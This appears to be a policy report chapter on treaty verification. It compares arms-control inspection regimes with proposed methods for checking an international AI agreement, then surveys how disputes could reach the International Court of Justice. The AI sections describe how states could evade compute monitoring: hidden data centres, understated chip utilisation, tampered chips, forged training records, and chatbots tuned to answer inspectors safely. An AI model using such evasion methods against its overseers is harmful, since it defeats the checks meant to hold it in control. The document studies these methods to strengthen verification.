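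The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, ran much of it. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat, and no outside inspector could check. Western governments learned the scale of the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989. American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and left convinced that the work was offensive, despite their hosts' denials. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak.

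By 2001 negotiators had drafted a protocol with compulsory declarations, randomly chosen visits and investigations of suspected sites. The United States rejected it that July, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The first objection is serious, because a vaccine factory can grow anthrax in the same tanks, and accounting for material is little use when a vial of bacteria can be grown into kilograms. A laboratory can also sterilise its equipment before inspectors arrive. Yet the visits of 1991, though they proved nothing, persuaded experienced scientists that something was wrong. Regular visits would have made a programme as large as the Soviet one much harder to hide, but they would do far less against a small laboratory.

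Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) resumed talks on compliance and verification, among other subjects, in a working group that is due to report to a conference in 2027. Five days of negotiation remained after the group's August 2026 session, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Delegates had made progress on a mechanism for reviewing new science but remained divided over controls on transferring materials and technology. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that new measures must also cover AI-enabled risks and threats to agriculture and materiel.

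### Counting missiles and listening for explosions

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia in force from February 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each missile, bomber and launcher had its own identifying number. The two sides exchanged data on them twice a year and notified each other when one moved or changed status. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts stated how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors then chose one missile to check. The hosts opened its nose but kept the warheads covered, so inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

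Each side also used its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, known as national technical means, and the treaty forbade interfering with them. The methods reinforced one another. A missile that appeared in a satellite image but not in the data would have been evidence of cheating, and the next inspection could expose a false warhead count.

The United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections under New START when they paused them in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia never allowed them to resume. It suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States then stopped sending its own data. Satellite images could still show silos, but not the warheads inside the missiles. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

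Nuclear tests are easier to detect because they produce signals that the tester cannot fully suppress. The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has about 300 working stations, which record ground tremors, sound in the oceans and very low-frequency sound in the air, and filter the air for radioactive material. North Korea's first test, in October 2006, had a yield of less than a kiloton, but more than 20 seismic stations recorded it. Two weeks later, a station in northern Canada picked up traces of radioactive xenon, a gas that nuclear explosions release. But the network detected no xenon from the 2009 test, and xenon from the February 2013 test reached a Japanese station only after 55 days.

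The network's staff send the data to governments, which must decide for themselves whether a state has tested a weapon. That was easy with North Korea because it announced its tests. A much smaller explosion in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock, might escape detection or look like a minor earthquake.

### What made a technology checkable

A treaty is easiest to verify when the smallest violation that matters is larger than the smallest one inspectors can reliably find.

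| Technology | What inspectors can count | What others can detect from outside | Smallest violation that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic missiles | Missiles, launchers and warheads | Silos, submarines and bombers | Dozens of extra warheads |
| Nuclear tests | Explosions | Tremors and radioactive gas | One explosion |
| Nuclear material | Kilograms | Large plants, particles near a site | One significant quantity |
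| Chemical weapons | Tonnes of agent, munitions | Little before an attack | Tonnes for an army, kilograms for terrorists |
| Biological weapons | Very little that lasts | Little before an outbreak | A vial that someone can grow |

New START could tolerate some uncertainty because two hidden warheads would hardly have affected the balance between states with more than a thousand each. A ban on biological weapons can tolerate almost no uncertainty. The size of violation that matters also depends on the treaty's purpose. Inspections of large chemical plants can help prevent a state from arming its troops, but a sect such as Aum Shinrikyo can make enough sarin to kill people without a plant that inspectors would visit.

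Civilian use makes checking harder because inspectors must judge what equipment is for as well as whether it is there. Ordinary businesses don't need missile silos, but many use fermentation tanks. Nuclear power is also civilian, but a reactor normally doesn't need uranium enriched to 90%, so inspectors can distinguish most peaceful work from weapons work by measuring enrichment. Checking also depends on how long evidence lasts. Uranium particles can remain in a building for years, while bacteria may be gone within hours. AI chips can be counted, as missiles can, but a trained model can be copied, much as bacteria multiply.

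The technology is still only part of the explanation. South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. After it revealed the programme in 1993, it gave the IAEA its production records and access to its sites, including ones it had never declared. Inspectors compared decades of production with the remaining stock and found no sign that highly enriched uranium was missing. In Iran, inspectors are looking for the same kind of material without current records or access to the main sites.

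## Checking compliance with an AI agreement

South Africa convinced nuclear inspectors by opening its records and its sites, and a government with advanced AI would have to do much the same. Inspectors would need to know where its AI chips are, what the chips are running, and whether it has any undeclared chips. No treaty yet gives anyone the right to check these things. Researchers have worked out in some detail how inspectors could do so, but most of the necessary tools are unfinished.

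### What there is to inspect

The hardware is the easiest part to check, because AI chips are costly and come from a handful of firms. Large AI data centres hold thousands of these chips and use so much electricity that they often have their own substations. The software is much harder to check, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be copied without leaving a physical trace. The same chips that can train a forbidden model also have many lawful uses, such as answering customers' questions or simulating the weather.

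*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, and has not been peer-reviewed. It divides the inspectors' task into four claims to test: a developer has described its declared work accurately, that work follows the rules, its known data centres are not secretly doing other large jobs, and it has no hidden data centres. A cheat needs to fool the inspectors on only one of these points. If inspectors would catch 95% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, a government that wanted to cheat would build a hidden data centre, and the real detection rate would be about 20%.

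Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of chips for months. With a much lower limit, inspectors would have to check consumer electronics, because 100 high-end gaming cards have about as much computing power as 33 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At that ratio, fewer than 50 gaming cards would match the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft treaty lets anyone keep unmonitored.

### Finding and tracking the chips

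Before co-writing the MIRI draft, Aaron Scher studied how to verify such limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Developers can increasingly spread one training run over many buildings, and a hidden building may be hard to spot, but new chips all come from a few factories. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites, install cameras and make sure no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but warns that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

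Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and secretly moved 1,000 of them. According to a formula used for sampling plutonium containers, inspectors who looked for about 230 randomly chosen chips would have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing. But the formula works only for chips on the country's declared list. Inspectors could track new chips from the factory to their destruction, but finding chips sold before the treaty would require searching sites and old sales records. The later the list begins, the more chips will have to be traced this way.

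Chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay before each answer would set an upper limit on its distance from that server. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 km away. The chip would sign its answer with a secret digital key. If someone extracted the key, another computer could answer in the chip's place, so Scher and Thiergart expect that this method will need better-protected chips.

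*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspections of data centres, and live video tours in which an auditor directs the camera, as relatively established. It suggests that governments try out such methods on chips subject to export controls before they need them for a treaty. This is sensible because a buyer who wants chips has a reason to accept an inspection now. A successful trial would not prove that the methods work between the United States and China, since neither could threaten to withhold chips that the other makes for itself.

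None of this would reveal a data centre full of chips that never appeared on a list. Satellite images may show the building or its heat, but Baker and colleagues treat them only as a supplement because a determined state could hide a site underground or in a building that seems to have another purpose. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal an undersea site, but says it is unclear whether one large enough to train a frontier model could feasibly be built. Baker and colleagues point out that a government would probably have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such construction, and that its employees might talk.

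### Six ways to check what the chips are doing

An inspector can count the chips in a building without learning what they are computing. Baker and colleagues propose six methods, which they call layers. If fully developed, each could test all four claims on its own.

| Layer | What inspectors would learn | What they could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The code, data and models a chip has used | Work on chips that someone has tampered with | Some features exist, but probably not secure enough |
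| Network taps | The data passing between chips | Encrypted data, or data that bypasses the tap | Devices and analysis unfinished |
| Analogue sensors | Power use and other physical signs | Work within the margin of error | Devices and analysis unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | A small and loyal team | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Contradictions in employees' accounts | People who lie well | Could start with little preparation |
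| National intelligence | What agencies can collect without permission | A well-guarded project | Already in use |

Baker and colleagues give no timetable or budget for any of the layers. Judging by the figures they do give, the three technical layers would probably be slow, and the most thorough of them could be very expensive.

### Security features inside the chips

Some chips already have secure boot, which allows only approved system software to run. That software could sign a certificate recording which code and data produced a model. Another chip feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on their secret data without either seeing the other's data. An inspector could use it to test a company's model without taking a copy. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds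 privacy software.

This layer would give inspectors the most direct evidence, because the other five infer a chip's work from outside. But inspectors would have to trust the chips they are inspecting. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection of an Intel security component that had been officially certified to a high level. For 2024, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in the relevant technologies of its own chips and those of its rival AMD. Those companies wanted their chips to be secure. Under an AI agreement, a chip's designer might be helping its government to cheat, and Chinese inspectors would have to rely on American chips, or American inspectors on Chinese ones.

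Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after making the chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. According to one source, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone, so replacing every insecure chip today would cost much more.

A more drastic version would make chips block any work the treaty forbids. This would work even in a hidden data centre, but whoever controlled the approvals could shut down another country's computers. Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown would reduce that danger. Even so, neither the United States nor China seems likely to accept such a restriction on computers its armed forces use.

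### Devices attached to the chips

A network tap copies some of the data that passes between chips. Inspectors would compare this sample with the data they would expect from the company's declared work. A link between servers can carry around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds, so the tap could keep only a small part. The links between individual chips are faster still, and tapping them would mean redesigning equipment that the chip-makers regard as proprietary. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell from such samples whether a group of chips ran only the declared program.

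*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between the whole data centre and the outside world. One device on that connection could replace thousands inside the building. The device would not record traffic between the chips, so inspectors would still have to find out what happened to the data after it entered.

The most practical idea in Scher and Thiergart's report is to restrict the network between chips instead of reading its traffic. Inspectors could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. Chips that train one model together must constantly exchange large updates, but a chip answering a customer in text sends very little data. The company could therefore keep serving its customers but could not efficiently use all its chips for one training run.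 Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, plus inspectors on site, and no access to the company's code. The restriction would suit a treaty with a high compute threshold better than the MIRI draft, because a group of 128 chips as fast as H100s, running at 40% of peak speed, could alone reach the draft's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months.

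Analogue sensors measure physical signs of work, such as the electricity a chip draws. Inspectors would use them to check whether the work a company has declared accounts for all the hours its chips were running. The basic calculation is

chip-hours explained = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

where utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. The company declares one training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the inspector assumes 40% utilisation, the run explains 20.8 million chip-hours, or 96% of the total, and all seems well. But if the company's engineers actually achieved 50%, the run took only 16.7 million. In the other 4.9 million chip-hours they could have done almost 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of secret training, about three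 times the estimate for DeepSeek-V3.

If the inspector assumed 50% utilisation to be safe, an honest company that achieved only 40% would seem to be hiding almost a quarter of its computing. Utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%. Baker and colleagues hope that detailed power readings and models of each type of work will narrow this range, but they still expect this layer to suit only agreements under which a small share of undeclared computing does no serious harm.

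The calculation also depends on the declared run being genuine. Inspectors could test this by repeating randomly chosen parts of the run on computers they trust and comparing the results. The results can differ slightly even when the company is honest, because chips round numbers in different ways, and a dishonest company might invent records that pass the test. Researchers have found ways to detect several kinds of fake records, but only in limited experiments.

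Laboratory work on the sensors has begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. It cites a collection of recordings that covers training, running finished models and work unrelated to AI, including cases where someone hid training within work declared as serving customers. These are the right cases to study, but a laboratory controls its own chip and sensor, while a treaty inspector would need readings from thousands of chips in a building the suspect owns.

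Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one type of secure device that attaches to existing chips in less than two years. Funding has been modest for such a task. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for research on these devices in 2024, and between $2 million and $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider range of hardware controls. If every AI chip needed its own tap or sensor, manufacturers would have to produce millions of them.

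### Employees and intelligence agencies

Large AI projects are hard to keep secret because many people work on them. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google DeepMind 1,254 to Gemini. Builders, electricians and suppliers may also notice an undeclared data centre.

A government that wanted to cheat would try to prevent its employees from talking to inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that companies regularly send staff to an office that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so that nobody could tell who had reported something. Each employee would check the company's declarations about their own work. An engineer who knew nothing of a treaty violation might still notice that the company had declared twice as many chips for a project as it used. Rewards could help too. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10–30% of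 the fines that their information leads to, and paid about $600 million in 2023. Rewards also tempt people to invent accusations, so inspectors would need independent confirmation before paying.

Inspectors would also interview employees who do not want to report anything, asking several people about the same project and looking for contradictions. Intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit informants and break into networks without permission from the suspected government. Their evidence is difficult to use in public, and a state without a large intelligence service would have to trust what the United States or China said the other was doing.

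The two reports disagree about how much employees would reveal. Scher and Thiergart call whistleblower programmes and interviews "likely to be effective", whereas Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the more cautious view, since its scale stayed hidden until one of its many employees defected. An AI project might need far fewer people, and the number will fall further as AI systems take over more of the engineering. These methods are still the best to start with because they require no new inventions.

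### What six imperfect methods add up to

Combining several weak methods can make detection likely. Nobody has measured the real detection rates, but suppose for illustration that each of the six methods has a 30% chance of catching a violation. If the methods are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.7⁶, or about 12%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

The methods are not fully independent, though. A small team of loyal employees could defeat the whistleblower programme, the interviews and the informants all at once. The taps and sensors work only where inspectors know there are chips to monitor, so a hidden data centre would escape both. The table shows how much this dependence matters if each method still catches 30% of violations on its own.

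| How the methods are related | Chance that at least one catches the violation |
|---|---|
| All six are independent | 88% |
| The three that rely on people succeed or fail together | 76% |
| The three technical ones also succeed or fail together | 51% |
| All six succeed or fail together | 30% |

A seventh method would therefore add little if it had the same weakness as the others. But some methods work better together than the arithmetic suggests. A government needs engineers to tamper with sensors or chips, and any of them might report it. An employee programme therefore provides its own evidence and also makes the technical checks harder to defeat.

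Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each method wrongly raised suspicion about an honest state in 5% of inspection periods, six independent methods would produce at least one false alarm in about 26% of periods, and a treaty that punished every alarm would soon collapse. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then examine the suspicious site or project more closely, and only then demand more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, they could ask the state to switch off some of its chips during the investigation, which would stop a violation at those sites but could be very costly for an innocent company.

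### Inspection without giving away secrets

Each of these methods could expose valuable information. A frontier model's weights may have cost its developer billions of dollars, and anyone who copied them would have the model too. The files may also contain customers' data or military work. The American drug industry's fear for its trade secrets helped to defeat inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends inspecting only the largest groups of AI chips, partly to protect such secrets. This would exempt most companies, but the few it covered would have the most valuable secrets.

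To protect a developer's secrets, an agreement could limit inspectors to measurements that both sides have approved in advance. A test could report only "pass" or "fail", which is a single bit of information. Even 1,000 such answers would amount to 125 bytes, while the weights of a large model can take up terabytes, so nobody could steal a model this way. But a single bit can be valuable if it shows whether a rival uses a particular training method. Fixed tests also don't work when a developer does something nobody foresaw. A human inspector could follow up a strange result with new questions, but each answer would reveal more of the developer's secrets.

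Another answer is equipment that both sides trust. They would agree on a simple, public design for the taps and sensors, and each would take apart a random sample to look for hidden functions. For more demanding analysis, the inspectors would supply and guard a small group of computers in a room inside a building controlled by the inspected state. The inspectors could then be sure that the computers had run the right tests, while the inspected state could check everything and everyone that left the building. Taking apart a simple sensor is much easier than proving that a modern AI chip contains no hidden circuit, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". The June 2026 proposal to monitor a data centre's outside connection is meant to avoid needing a processor that both sides trust.

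Processing the data on site also helps, because the weights and customers' data never leave the company's premises. The company would still have to store its training records and some of its users' questions long enough for inspectors to sample them, which could conflict with privacy law. Baker and colleagues suggest short storage periods and exemptions for small users. Such an exemption is a weakness unless inspectors check the size of the users who claim it.

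Even a list of data centres is sensitive because it could help an attacker choose targets. Iran's refusal to disclose the location of its uranium shows that a state may withhold such information. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. That precedent is less reassuring for a country that cannot retaliate if someone attacks its data centres.

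### What governments could check today

How well inspectors could check compliance with a cap on training runs depends mostly on how high the cap is. The table's figures are calculated for chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40% of that speed.

| Cap on training compute | Chips needed to reach it in 100 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | About 290 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | About 2,900 |
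| 10²⁶ FLOP | About 29,000 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | About 290,000 |

Governments would have a reasonable chance today of detecting a training run that needs 29,000 chips if they had inspectors at the declared sites and intelligence agencies looking for others. Detection would not be certain, because the chips could be spread over many sites and no method can yet prove what they are all doing. A run that needs 290 chips is far below the scale for which Baker and colleagues designed their methods. The MIRI draft's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore depend on tracking almost every AI chip in the world, which no government can do at present. More efficient algorithms will make even a higher cap less reliable.

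A cap on how many chips a country may own would be easier to check than a limit on how it uses them, because inspectors would have to find and count the chips but would not need to know what the chips were computing. The cap would also restrict harmless work, since a company that needed more chips to serve hospitals would face the same limit as one training a forbidden model.

Governments could verify very little of a ban on research, because a small team can work on algorithms with few chips. Inspectors might notice large experiments from the chips they use, and employees might report a forbidden project, but both would be weak evidence against a state that wanted to hide its work. Inspections could also do harm, because officials would have to question scientists about their ideas and read their unpublished work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that people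 could misuse verification methods, and that studying these methods might help evaders. A government could more easily verify a narrower ban on very large experiments, but that ban would miss discoveries that need only a few chips.

Limits on how AI is used vary in how easily they can be checked. An inspector can already test a public chatbot by asking it forbidden questions, though a dishonest company might recognise the inspector and make the chatbot give safer answers. Requirements are easier to check than prohibitions, because a company can produce evidence that it ran a safety test, whereas nobody can easily prove that the company never used a model for a cyberattack. Inspectors would see little of secret or military uses. A few chips may be enough to run a trained model, and once its weights are public, anyone can run it outside the inspected data centres.

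A duty to report incidents is the easiest of the four to start checking, because inspectors could use ordinary audits of company records. In the Medicare case, an inspector with access to OpenAI's internal record and its email to Services Australia could have established the four-week delay without seeing the model's weights or code. Inspectors could also stage a harmless intrusion in a test network and see whether the company noticed and reported it. Audits would be less useful if a company ignored its duty to keep logs. They would also fail if a government ordered a company to keep quiet about an attack the government had wanted. Other states would then again depend on the victim's records, whistleblowers and their own intelligence services.

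## Bringing a dispute before an international court

If inspectors report that a state has broken an AI treaty and the state denies it, another party may want a court to decide who is right. The court needs jurisdiction, the legal power to decide the case, which depends on the consent of the states involved. All 193 UN members are parties to the statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), but that alone does not allow other states to sue them there.

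### Three ways to consent

Two states can make a special agreement that sends a particular dispute to the Court. They can also join a treaty with a clause that lets one party sue another over the treaty, as Article IX of the Genocide Convention does. Under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute, a state can also deposit a standing declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in advance for disputes with any state that has done the same. Iceland deposited one on 26 February 2026, which brought the total to 75, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Law in Brief*.

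The United States made a declaration accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946 and ended it in 1986. China's Nationalist government also made one in 1946, but the People's Republic told the UN in 1972 that it did not recognise it. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever made one. The United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council with a declaration in force, and that declaration excludes several kinds of dispute, including any with a present or former member of the Commonwealth. Standing declarations therefore can't be used to bring a case against the United States or China, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

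Treaty clauses are more promising, though states can often opt out of them. The United States joined the Genocide Convention on condition that it could not be sued under Article IX without its specific consent. In 2005, after losing the case about Mexican prisoners that later led to *Medellín*, it left the protocol that had given the Court jurisdiction. It still takes part in some of the Court's proceedings. In March 2026 it filed a declaration of intervention in South Africa's genocide case against Israel, according to the NUS Centre for International Law's *ICT Bulletin Issue 5* (2026). Intervention lets a state give the judges its own reading of a treaty in a case between other states.

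### Which court could hear what

The ICJ is one of several possible forums.

| Forum | Who can sue whom | What it can order | Main obstacle for an AI claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Court of Justice | A state can sue a state that has consented | An end to the breach, assurances, reparation | No general consent from the United States or China |
| International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea | Mainly parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, against each other | Similar remedies, and the release of ships and crews | The dispute must concern the sea, and the United States is not a party |
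| Arbitration | States that agree to it, and sometimes companies | Whatever the agreement allows, often compensation | Both sides must agree, in advance or afterwards |
| World Trade Organization panels | Member governments, against each other | A change to an unlawful trade measure, with trade sanctions if the loser refuses | Only trade rules count, and the loser can block the result by appealing |
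| International Criminal Court | Its prosecutor can charge individuals | Prison, fines, reparations to victims | It tries four kinds of crime and cannot try states or companies |

The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) still has no members, so a government that loses at the panel stage can appeal and keep the ruling from taking legal effect. China, the European Union and others have agreed to use arbitrators for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined them.

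Arbitration is the most adaptable option because the two sides choose the judges, the rules and the degree of secrecy. The Permanent Court of Arbitration (2026), which provides staff and premises for arbitral tribunals, administered 251 cases in 2025, 53 of them new.

The International Criminal Court could try an officer who used an AI system to commit a war crime, but an accident like the Medicare intrusion is not a crime it can try. The court has also had a difficult year. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two Weeks in Review* (2026) noted the removal of its prosecutor, Karim Khan, in August, and another *Two Weeks in Review* (2026) noted in October that Washington had announced further sanctions on the court.

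### Who may sue

A claimant must show standing, meaning a legal interest in the case. Usually the claimant has suffered the injury itself, but some treaties protect an interest that all their parties share. Gambia had no direct connection with the Myanmar army's attacks on the Rohingya minority, but it sued Myanmar over them in November 2019. Myanmar objected, but the ICJ ruled in July 2022 that any party to the Genocide Convention has standing to enforce it, as CNN's *Myanmar genocide case can go ahead, top UN court rules* (2022) reported. A treaty against catastrophic AI accidents would probably protect such a shared interest. Its drafters should state this expressly, because the state that suffers an intrusion may depend too heavily on American or Chinese technology to sue.

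The ICJ will also not decide a case if it would first have to judge the conduct of a state that has not consented to its jurisdiction. Nicaragua has sued Germany, accusing it of facilitating genocide in Gaza by supporting Israel. Germany argued in 2024 that the court could not rule on this without judging Israel, which is not a party to the case. In September 2026 Germany asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction, according to AFP's *Germany urges top UN court to toss out Gaza genocide case* (2026). A state bringing a claim over AI might try to sue a country that merely hosts the servers because that country has accepted the court's jurisdiction. The claim could fail under this rule if it depended on showing that the developer's home state had broken the law.

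### The Marshall Islands cases

A legal dispute must also exist before the claimant files. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, lost on this point. It filed applications against nine nuclear-armed states on 24 April 2014, according to *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, by the London law firm Fietta. It argued that they had broken their duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith. Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction by declaration. The other six would have had to consent to the case, and none did.

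The Marshall Islands wanted the Court to order the three states to take all steps necessary to comply within a year, according to the ILA Reporter's *Nuclear Disarmament Reappears at the International Court of Justice* (2017). On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed all three claims without deciding whether any of them had broken the duty to negotiate. The British case was the closest, with an eight to eight vote that the president settled with his casting vote, according to the International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016).

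The majority held that a dispute exists only if the respondent "was aware, or could not have been unaware" that the claimant opposed its position. In 2013 the Marshall Islands urged the nuclear powers to intensify their efforts but did not accuse them of wrongdoing. In February 2014 it accused them of failing to meet their legal obligations, but it did so at a conference in Mexico that Britain did not attend, and it named nothing that Britain in particular had done. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) adds that votes on UN resolutions did not establish a dispute, because one resolution may contain many different propositions. The lawsuit itself could not create the dispute either, because Britain would have had no chance to respond before being sued.

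Judge James Crawford pointed out in his dissent that the International Court of Justice had never before rejected a case outright on this ground. The awareness test is hard to reconcile with the Court's own statement that a claimant need not give notice. Still, a claimant can easily satisfy it with a letter that identifies the duty, the conduct and the breach. Such a letter would have come too late for the Marshall Islands, because in February 2017 Britain changed its declaration to exclude disputes about nuclear disarmament unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also consented and took part. Any state with a declaration could exclude disputes about AI in much the same way.

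### Emergency orders

A case can last for years, so a claimant may ask the ICJ for provisional measures, which are orders that protect its rights in the meantime. The claimant has to show that the Court probably has jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. The Court can issue an order within a day, as it did in March 1999 after Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. Arizona executed him anyway, and in 2001 the Court held that such orders are binding.

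Ukraine obtained an order against Russia's invasion in March 2022, 18 days after filing its case. Russia was still attacking Ukraine in April 2026, in violation of the order, according to the Associated Press' *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary* (2026). In an AI case, such an order might come too late even if the government would obey it, because a large training run can finish within weeks and no court can recall a model's weights once someone has published them.

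### Evidence and experts

The claimant normally has to prove its facts. The ICJ can ask a government for documents, but if the government refuses, the Court can only take formal note of the refusal. The Court can also appoint its own experts. In *Corfu Channel* it sent naval officers to the Albanian coast, and their tests showed that lookouts there should have noticed anyone laying mines. In *Pulp Mills* it appointed none, although the two sides had submitted extensive and conflicting scientific evidence, and two judges criticised the Court for trying to weigh that evidence alone. Judges in an AI case would need experts from the start, because few of them could interpret the logs and code.

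Direct proof is not always necessary. On 19 November 2026 the ICJ held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the majority inferred the army's intent from the pattern of killings, sexual violence and attacks on children, and concluded that genocidal intent was "the only reasonable inference". Outlook India's *Rohingya Genocide Verdict* reports that the six dissenters doubted whether the evidence met that standard. A court could similarly infer a secret training run from chip purchases, electricity use and missing records. But judges demand stronger proof for graver charges, so a claimant would find it easier to prove that a state reported an incident late than that it hid a programme to build superintelligence.

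### Judgment and execution

An ICJ judgment is final and binds only the parties to the case. Gambia waited seven years for the Court to rule that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. The Court ordered Myanmar to end its continuing breaches (such as its failure to punish those responsible), give assurances that it would not repeat them, and provide reparations to Rohingya victims. The Court cannot enforce these orders itself (WGCU, *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya*, 2026). Under Article 94 of the UN Charter, the winning state can ask the Security Council to act, but any permanent member can veto the request.

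Nicaragua tried this route against the United States in 1984. Three days before Nicaragua sued, the United States announced that its declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The Court ignored this change because the declaration required six months' notice. After losing on jurisdiction in November 1984, the United States withdrew from the proceedings, and in October 1985 it gave notice that it was ending the declaration. It lost on the merits in June 1986 and that October vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. The General Assembly then voted 94 to 3 to call for compliance, without effect. A new Nicaraguan government, which wanted better relations with Washington, dropped the claim for compensation in 1991, and the United States never paid.

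China refused to take part when the Philippines began arbitration over the South China Sea in January 2013. Both countries are parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which makes arbitration compulsory for many disputes and lets the president of the law-of-the-sea tribunal appoint arbitrators when a party will not. In July 2016 the five arbitrators ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the sea. China called the award "null and void" and has kept its bases there. The Philippines did gain a ruling that other governments cite when they reject China's claims, but a similar ruling under a treaty meant to stop a dangerous training run would do little if the losing government ignored it.

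### How often states obey

Compliance is usually better than it was in these two cases. In a 2004 study, Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams found that states had complied with about two-thirds of the ICJ's judgments. Colter Paulson, also in 2004, examined 14 of the Court's final judgments since 1987 and found compliance problems in five. William Davey put compliance with adverse WTO rulings at about 83% in the dispute system's first ten years.

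These figures are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Many ICJ cases concern borders that both governments wanted to settle, and Eric Posner and John Yoo found in 2005 that compliance was much higher when the two sides had brought the case together than when one had sued the other. Governments also keep their most important security disputes away from judges when they can. The studies also use different definitions of compliance, so a state that obeys slowly or partly may count as compliant in one and noncompliant in another.

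Great powers sometimes obey international rulings against them. The United States lifted tariffs on steel in December 2003 after losing at the WTO, and China ended its export quotas on rare earths, metals used in electronics, in 2015 after losing there. In both cases, the winning side could have lawfully imposed trade sanctions if the loser had refused to comply, and the loser could comply without giving up anything it considered vital to its security. A ruling on AI might meet the same conditions if it required a government to hand over a late incident report, but would not if it required the government to abandon a military lead.

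### Asking for an advisory opinion

When a state refuses to be sued, others can sometimes put the legal question behind the dispute to the ICJ through the UN. The General Assembly and the Security Council may request an advisory opinion on any legal question, and UN agencies authorised by the Assembly may request one on legal questions within their own work. The General Assembly requested the climate opinion in resolution 77/276 of March 2023, according to Mondaq's *ICJ Climate Advisory Opinion*. The International Labour Organization asked the Court in 2023 whether one of its own conventions protects the right to strike. In May 2026 the Court answered that it does, according to Associated Press' *United Nations top court says right to strike is protected*.

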